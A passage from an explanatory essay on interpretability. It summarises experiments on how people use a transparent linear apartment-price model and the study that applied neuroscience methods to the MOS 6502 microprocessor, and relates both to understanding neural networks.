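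Researchers may not need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Gauderis and colleagues likewise hold that an explanation's quality depends partly on its user's goals and abilities, although they prefer the most concise of equally faithful explanations.

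Modular addition supports this view up to a point. The remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network needs, the pizza formula shows which pairs would be hardest without a correction, and the integral gives a guaranteed limit on the MLP's error. All three can be true of the same network because they describe it at different levels of detail. But the clock and disc accounts disagree about whether attention or the ReLU neurons combine the two angles, and they can't both be right about that step.

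## A visible price formula and a fully mapped microprocessor

The researchers who disagree about modular addition had to reconstruct the network's method from its weights. Two other studies used systems whose workings were already known. One gave people a formula for apartment prices that takes a few seconds to work through, and the other applied neuroscience methods to a computer chip whose wiring is completely mapped.

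### Guessing what a formula will predict

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people recruited online to estimate what apartments in one New York neighborhood had sold for. Most of them had help from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) printed the instructions in an earlier version of the paper. They give the simpler of two models as

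price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other model had six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers set up the models and chose the test apartments so that both models gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups used the two-input or the eight-input model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment. After practicing on ten apartments, participants estimated the prices of 12 new ones. Those with a model first guessed the model's prediction, then saw the actual prediction before giving their own estimate.

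The simulation error is the gap between a person's guess and the model's prediction. The deviation is the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own estimate, and it is small when people follow the model. The table gives the averages for the ten ordinary apartments, along with how far people's own estimates were from the real price.

| Model | Simulation error | Deviation | Error in own estimate |
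|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| 8 inputs, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| 2 inputs, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| 8 inputs, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula predicted the model's output much better than the other groups. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none, which fits Lipton's view that whether a person can simulate a model depends more on its size than its type. Even with the short formula, the average guess was off by about a tenth of a typical price, although a little arithmetic would have given almost exactly the right figure.

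Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. They followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, though copying either would have made their prices for the ordinary apartments more accurate. They reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input model, but this difference did not reappear in a second experiment.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

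The last apartment in the test was invented. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the short formula prices it at

$1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly fit. The apartment has no real selling price, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were confident that the model's price was far too high.

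For this apartment, a large deviation means people noticed the mistake and corrected for it. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who didn't. The researchers had expected the opposite. They repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people, and got the same result.

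The effect was weaker for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with no model priced it more accurately than people with one, and those who saw the model's coefficients made the largest errors. But seeing the coefficients did not reliably change how far people deviated from the model.

Yet the researchers had used the coefficients to design the three-bathroom apartment. They could see that the model adds $350,000 for every extra bathroom, however small the apartment is, so they knew what kind of input would make it fail. The participants had the same information, but they were asked to guess the model's output, which requires applying the formula rather than questioning it. Noticing the mistake also takes some knowledge of apartments, which the formula doesn't supply. The short formula therefore brought people closer to behavior-level transparency by helping them predict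 the model's output, but it did not help them judge whether that output was right.

### Why visible coefficients might hide a mistake

In a third experiment, 1,000 participants priced all 12 apartments before they saw any model, and could then revise their estimates. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't.

One of the two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed for the difference is information overload: a screen full of coefficients distracts people from the apartment, so they overlook its odd layout. In the third experiment, participants had already studied each apartment without that distraction.

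The second reason is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the short formula had correctly guessed that the model would predict a high price, and that guess may have pulled their own estimate up. Those who saw no coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and this mistake may have helped them price the apartment.

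The fourth experiment tested this account on 800 people, using only the two-input model. It removed that anchor by leaving out the guessing step. Half the participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers added a more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives the average estimates.

| Coefficients | Message | 726 square feet (formula: $1.52 million) | 350 square feet (formula: $1.14 million) |
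|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | No | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden | No | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible | Yes | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden | Yes | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the model's inflated price. Anchoring on their own guesses can't explain this, because they hadn't made any. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank from $110,000 to $50,000 for the smaller one, where it was no longer statistically significant.

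This supports the idea that the coefficients kept people from noticing the layout. It is weaker evidence that people were overloaded, because the formula contains only three numbers. They may instead have trusted the price more because they could see where it came from, and a warning about the layout would have reduced that trust too.

The participants were laypeople doing a short task for a fixed payment, and experts might do better. But expertise may not be enough. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, which the paper cites, data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for interpreting models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not argue against transparent models, but they suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases and showing a model's internals only on request.

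The comparison with neural networks is limited, because every coefficient in the price formula belongs to a named input and has the same effect on every apartment. A network's weights have no such labels, and what one weight does depends on the rest of the network. The participants also had a complete and correct explanation, which nobody has for most networks. The experiments are therefore more relevant to what happens after researchers find an explanation. Since the participants did not always use theirs well, a correct description of a circuit might also fail to help people notice the model's mistakes. Researchers would have to test the description with its users to find out whether it helps.

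### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors connect, and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire.

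Engineers also know what the wiring is for. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. It adds two numbers using an adder, which is built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard neuroscience methods would recover this hierarchy if applied to the simulated chip as though it were a brain.

One of these methods is the lesion study, in which researchers damage part of a brain to see which abilities are lost, much as they ablate parts of a neural network. The researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in separate runs. They counted a game as lost if the system never drew its first frame.

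| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, and the games are programs stored outside the processor. Someone applying the usual reasoning would call some of these transistors "Donkey Kong transistors", a conclusion Jonas and Kording describe as "grossly misleading".

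To see how the error arises, suppose a chip has separate circuits for adding, shifting and comparing numbers. While starting up, game A adds and shifts, game B adds and compares, and game C only adds. The researchers test these three games but not game D, which adds and shifts.

| Broken circuit | Game A | Game B | Game C | Game D (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
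| Shifting | Fails | Runs | Runs | Fails |
| Comparing | Runs | Fails | Runs | Runs |

Games A and D both need the shifting circuit, but D was not among the three games tested. Breaking the circuit stops only game A among those three, so it looks like the circuit for game A. The measurements are all correct, but the label depends as much on which games were tested as on the circuit. The 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may be mislabeled too, because a game that draws its first frame without them may still fail later.

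The other methods also produced both facts and false leads. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five that the researchers show was directly involved in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring which regions influence one another correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results collect. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A search for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information.

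Jonas and Kording could tell accurate findings from misleading ones only because they already knew how the chip worked. They had a complete transistor-level description of the chip, and the simulator could reproduce its behavior in any game they ran. Neither provided the intermediate description, in terms of instructions, registers and adders, that lets an engineer explain that behavior.

### What better methods could have found

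The study divided neuroscientists. *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016) reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop, some listeners said they'd had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

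Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and that they evolved for particular tasks, whereas a small team designed the chip to run any program. So methods that suit one may not suit the other.

Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University agreed with the paper that it is hard to deduce what a circuit does by inspecting its parts, and that more data doesn't solve the problem. But he told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure to work out a chip doesn't mean a whole field will fail to work out the brain, given decades of research and specialized tools and theories. He compared this to astronomy, where astronomers learned little from records of the planets' motions until Kepler found laws that described them and Newton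 explained those laws through gravity.

Tyler Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes a procedure that might have worked on the chip. Researchers would set the voltages on a single transistor and record its output, then do the same with small groups of transistors until they recognized logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. With the wiring map, they could assemble these pieces into the hierarchy that engineers use. This seems plausible because each level of the chip has a short description that the next level can build on. Benster doubts that the procedure would transfer easily to the brain, since nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

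Jonas and Kording largely agree that better methods would have helped. They write that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was executing, for instance by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. They could also have looked for adders if they had started from the hypothesis that the chip contains them. They criticize the approaches neuroscientists were using, not what neuroscientists could achieve. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* similarly recommends using single lesions to test clear hypotheses rather than to map which part does what.

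Research on modular addition supports this advice. Nanda and colleagues first worked out from the weights that their network used waves of a few frequencies, then removed those frequencies to test the idea. Removing neurons one at a time would have shown which neurons mattered, but probably not that they were adding angles.

Networks are likely to be harder to understand than the chip in one respect. Engineers designed the chip in modules and wrote down what each was for, so a short description of the chip already existed when researchers studied it. Two years after the chip study, Kording and Lillicrap suggested that a trained network may have no such description.

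Networks also differ from the chip in where the task is stored. A processor's transistors stay the same whichever game it runs, so no transistor was dedicated to Donkey Kong. Sejnowski objected that in the brain "the software is the hardware", and this is also true of a trained network, whose weights contain what it has learned. A network could therefore have a neuron that serves only one task. But ablation on a few tasks can't distinguish such a neuron from a shared part that the other tested tasks happen not to use. To tell them apart, researchers have to test the neuron on many more tasks or work out what it computes.
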